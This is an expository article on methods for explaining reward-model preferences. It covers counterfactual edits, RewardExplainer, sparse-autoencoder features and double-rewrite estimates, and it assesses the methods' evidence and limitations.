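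Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. A reward model scores response A at 5.0 and response B at −3.0. The table lists four differences between the responses and, for each, shows what A would score if only that feature were changed to match B. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Difference | Response A | Response B | A's score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling time | 11 minutes (right) | 3 minutes (wrong) | 4.6 |
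| Length | 90 words | 25 words | 1.0 |
| Tone | friendly | curt | 3.5 |
| Layout | numbered steps | one paragraph | 3.8 |

In this pair, the extra length adds 4 points, while the correct time adds only 0.4. Someone who saw only the two responses would probably conclude that the model rewards correct answers.

None of the four changes takes A's score below B's. If B had scored 4.8, any of them would have reversed the choice, and if B had scored 2.0, only the shorter version of A would have lost. A pair near the decision boundary, where the two scores are almost equal, can therefore show that a small change reverses the choice, but not whether the change is important or trivial. It also helps to look at how far each change moves the score.

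### Changing one attribute at a time

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, edit real responses in this way. They start with a pair in which the reward model scores one response higher (the chosen one) than the other (the rejected one). GPT-4o then makes the chosen response worse, or the rejected one better, in one respect. The reward model scores the new version, and there are two possible outcomes:

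- If the preference flips, the edited response is a *counterfactual*: had the response been different in this way, the model would have chosen the other one.
- If the preference holds, it is a *semifactual*: even with this change, the choice would have been the same.

GPT-4o does this for 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, verbosity, assertiveness and whether the response avoids the question. To keep the edits local, it first lists the words in the response that relate to the attribute, then edits around those words.

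The researchers tested three fairly small reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, on three datasets. They found at least one counterfactual for each of the two responses in 80% of pairs about helpfulness and 69% of pairs about harmlessness, but in only 33% of pairs from HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer. Two methods that didn't target particular attributes produced counterfactuals for both responses in at most 26% of pairs in any dataset, mainly because they rarely improved a rejected response enough to outscore the other response.

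Jiang and colleagues describe a model's overall behaviour with a *preference flip rate* for each attribute, the share of pairs in which editing that attribute reverses the model's choice. An edit to the chosen response reverses the choice when it lowers the score by more than the pair's margin. The rate doesn't depend on the scale of a model's scores, which makes it useful for comparing models. But it does depend on the margins, so the same attribute can have a lower flip rate in a dataset with clearer preferences.

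One result supports the method. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmlessness data, and on that data it was most sensitive to edits that made the chosen response more harmful, less neutral, more revealing of private information or more willing to answer.

Edits can also reveal different reasons for the same choice. Two of the models preferred a response that refused to look up the owner of a phone number. The first model's preference flipped after edits to five attributes, including assertiveness and politeness. The second model's flipped only when the response became more revealing or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference has a more trustworthy basis, though a larger gap between the two responses' scores could also have made it harder to flip.

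The researchers choose typical pairs as illustrations. For each pair, they rank the 15 attributes by how much the edits change the score, then look for the pair whose ranking best matches the model's ranking over the whole dataset. In one typical pair, about betting on dog fights, the score unexpectedly rose when GPT-4o added "the hell" to a response. The researchers then collected 110 cases in which an edit had added this phrase, typically to a response such as "What do you mean?" The smaller models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of cases, while two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%.

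That edit adds two words, but many others were much larger. On the two datasets with short responses, the average edit distance was above 0.6, which suggests that GPT-4o changed more than half of the words. GPT-4o was prompted to make the response better or worse overall, as well as in the chosen attribute. So when an edit for "assertiveness" flips a preference, the cause may be a general loss of quality.

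### RewardExplainer

A fixed list of attributes can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include, and using one to explain each new pair takes many edits. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose causes in its own words, using the reward model's reactions to edits as feedback.

First, GPT-4o explains 4,825 pairs, and a smaller model learns to imitate its explanations. The smaller model then suggests several possible causes for each of 4,000 pairs, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation". Another language model tests each suggestion with two edits:

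- *Add*: it introduces the claimed cause into the lower-scored response, whose score should rise.
- *Remove*: it takes the claimed cause out of the higher-scored response, whose score should fall.

A second round of training makes the explainer more likely to propose causes that passed both tests and less likely to propose those that didn't. It can then explain a new pair without edits.

The researchers tested it on 300 new pairs, with three claimed causes for each. The table gives the share of claims that passed both tests for the version of RewardExplainer built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

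| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer, imitation only | RewardExplainer, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.05% | 35.57% | 32.33% | 48.44% |
| Skywork | 23.10% | 35.00% | 27.14% | 41.43% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.22% | 38.11% | 37.96% | 42.86% |

Imitation alone didn't make the small model better than GPT-4o, so the gain comes from the feedback. But even in the best case, more than half of the claims failed at least one test, and about a quarter failed both.

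The claims were much better at describing differences than at identifying causes. When a language model judged the FsfairX pairs using one claim as its only criterion, it picked the higher-scored response 91.56% of the time. So most claims described something the higher-scored response did more of, but fewer than half passed both tests. Some of the failures may be due to bad edits, but many of the differences the claims described probably had little effect on the score.

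The comparison with contrastive explanations is less fair than it looks. In the original method, researchers edit all 15 attributes and observe which ones matter. Here, GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair in advance, and 65% of its picks for FsfairX failed both tests. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score and the two tests were independent, only 25% would fail both. Many picks probably counted as failures because the responses didn't clearly differ in that attribute or the editor couldn't change it. Part of RewardExplainer's lead may therefore come from describing real differences more often, not from identifying which ones matter.

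Both tests are also fairly weak, since any score change in the right direction counts as a pass. In one pair, the user asks why cattle can fly, and the claimed reason for the preference is that the higher-scoring response answers directly before adding context. Adding a direct answer raised the lower score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing it reduced the higher score from 7.1 to 5.8. The claim passed both tests, but neither edit came close to reversing the preference, so Jiang and colleagues would call both edited responses semifactuals.

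In a clearer example, the user asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. Both responses are wrong, but RM-Mistral gave 4.8 to the one that shows its steps and 2.4 to the one that doesn't. Removing the steps lowered the first score by 3.6 points, which put it below the second.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to reduce biases. They added a suspected bias, such as padding, to rejected responses and trained the reward models on the new pairs together with ordinary ones. FsfairX's accuracy on a test of such biases rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the targeted pairs account for only about 40% of the gain.

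### Sparse autoencoder features in reward models

Researchers can also look for causes inside a reward model. In 2024, researchers on an informal project trained sparse autoencoders on a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 7 billion parameters. They used the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins out of about 155,000, and estimated how much the score would change without each feature. They then labeled each feature using the texts in which removing it changed the score most, so they selected extreme examples twice.

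It did test some of the labels by writing new text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score, as expected from the labels. Removing the related features then lowered the score, though not always to its original level. No edits based on labels about films and famous people succeeded.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. If zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ its weight, the score is

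r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M.

Each feature contributes exactly zᵢwᵢ to the score, so no edits are needed to measure its contribution. The feature's meaning remains uncertain. GPT-4o labeled each feature using texts from another preference dataset that activate it, and the paper doesn't specify whether these were those that activate it most strongly.

One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations". Its printed examples include a warning about sharing sensitive information and the line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Adding that closing line to a response about cooking would help show whether the feature responds to ethics or to politeness. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a safety feature by changing its weight. The scores of good responses to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. This test shows which responses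 activate the feature, but not what in the text activates it.

SARM reads its features at the last token of a response, so the cause usually lies earlier in the text. (Some image features have a similar problem, when their most active patch isn't the one that caused the activation.)

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by how much their activation differs between chosen and rejected responses in safety data. GPT-4o rated the top 100 as much more relevant to safety than 100 random features, and its ratings exactly matched human ones for more than 80% of a separate sample of 500. But a feature's relevance to safety doesn't determine what it rewards. GPT-4o described the top feature as responding to content that promotes harm, although the feature's positive score means it is more active in the chosen responses. The feature may respond to refusals that mention the harm, which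 researchers could test by editing the text.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects the features whose frequency differs most between preferred and rejected responses, then takes their labels from Neuronpedia rather than from the preference data. The paper lists four of the top ten features for a dataset about truthfulness, including "negation or disagreement" and "wrong, untrue remarks". These labels sound plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't check them with edits. Their reward model was right 90% to 94% of the time on three datasets, compared with 88% to 93% when they used random directions instead, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter.

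### Edits that change too much

An edit can identify a cause only if it doesn't change anything else that affects the score. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to start with a consonant. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so a change in score could come from those corrections.

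Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original attribute, and the researchers compare it with the first rewrite instead of with the original. One review had these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points (−7.6 minus −5.6). With two rewrites, the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more.

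RewardExplainer's tests use single rewrites. Its prompts tell the editor not to correct mistakes, and two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, although one of the two had also made the edits. But the edit in the cattle example still corrected a mistake. The lower-scored response contradicted itself about whether cattle can fly, so adding "No—cattle cannot fly" made it more accurate as well as more direct. A useful control would be to test claims taken from unrelated pairs and count how many pass.

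Double rewriting can substantially change conclusions about real reward models. Reber and colleagues compared it with subtracting the average score of short responses from that of long ones. The simpler method gave much larger effects of length, so they suggest that much of the apparent length bias comes from other differences between long and short responses. Movva and colleagues' win rates could have the same problem, because a regression can adjust only for measured differences. The length bias that Fein and colleagues report is consistent with this result, since the bias can be real but smaller than the simpler method's estimate.

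The correction assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. Neither assumption always holds. In one of the reviews in *RATE*, the reviewer calls a film the worst movie and says they gave it a 2 instead of a 1 to be kind. GPT-4o made the review positive by changing "worst" to "best", which left it contradicting itself. Changing the word back would remove the contradiction, so the error occurs only in the positive version and doesn't cancel. A reward model might also react to such unnatural text in ways it rarely does in practice.

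Some attributes are hard to change without changing others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes a prompt for making responses vaguer by covering more topics in less detail. A second prompt makes the vague response more specific again, with an instruction to keep it about the same length. That prevents length from distorting the comparison, but the two versions still differ in both breadth and detail, so either could cause a difference in score.
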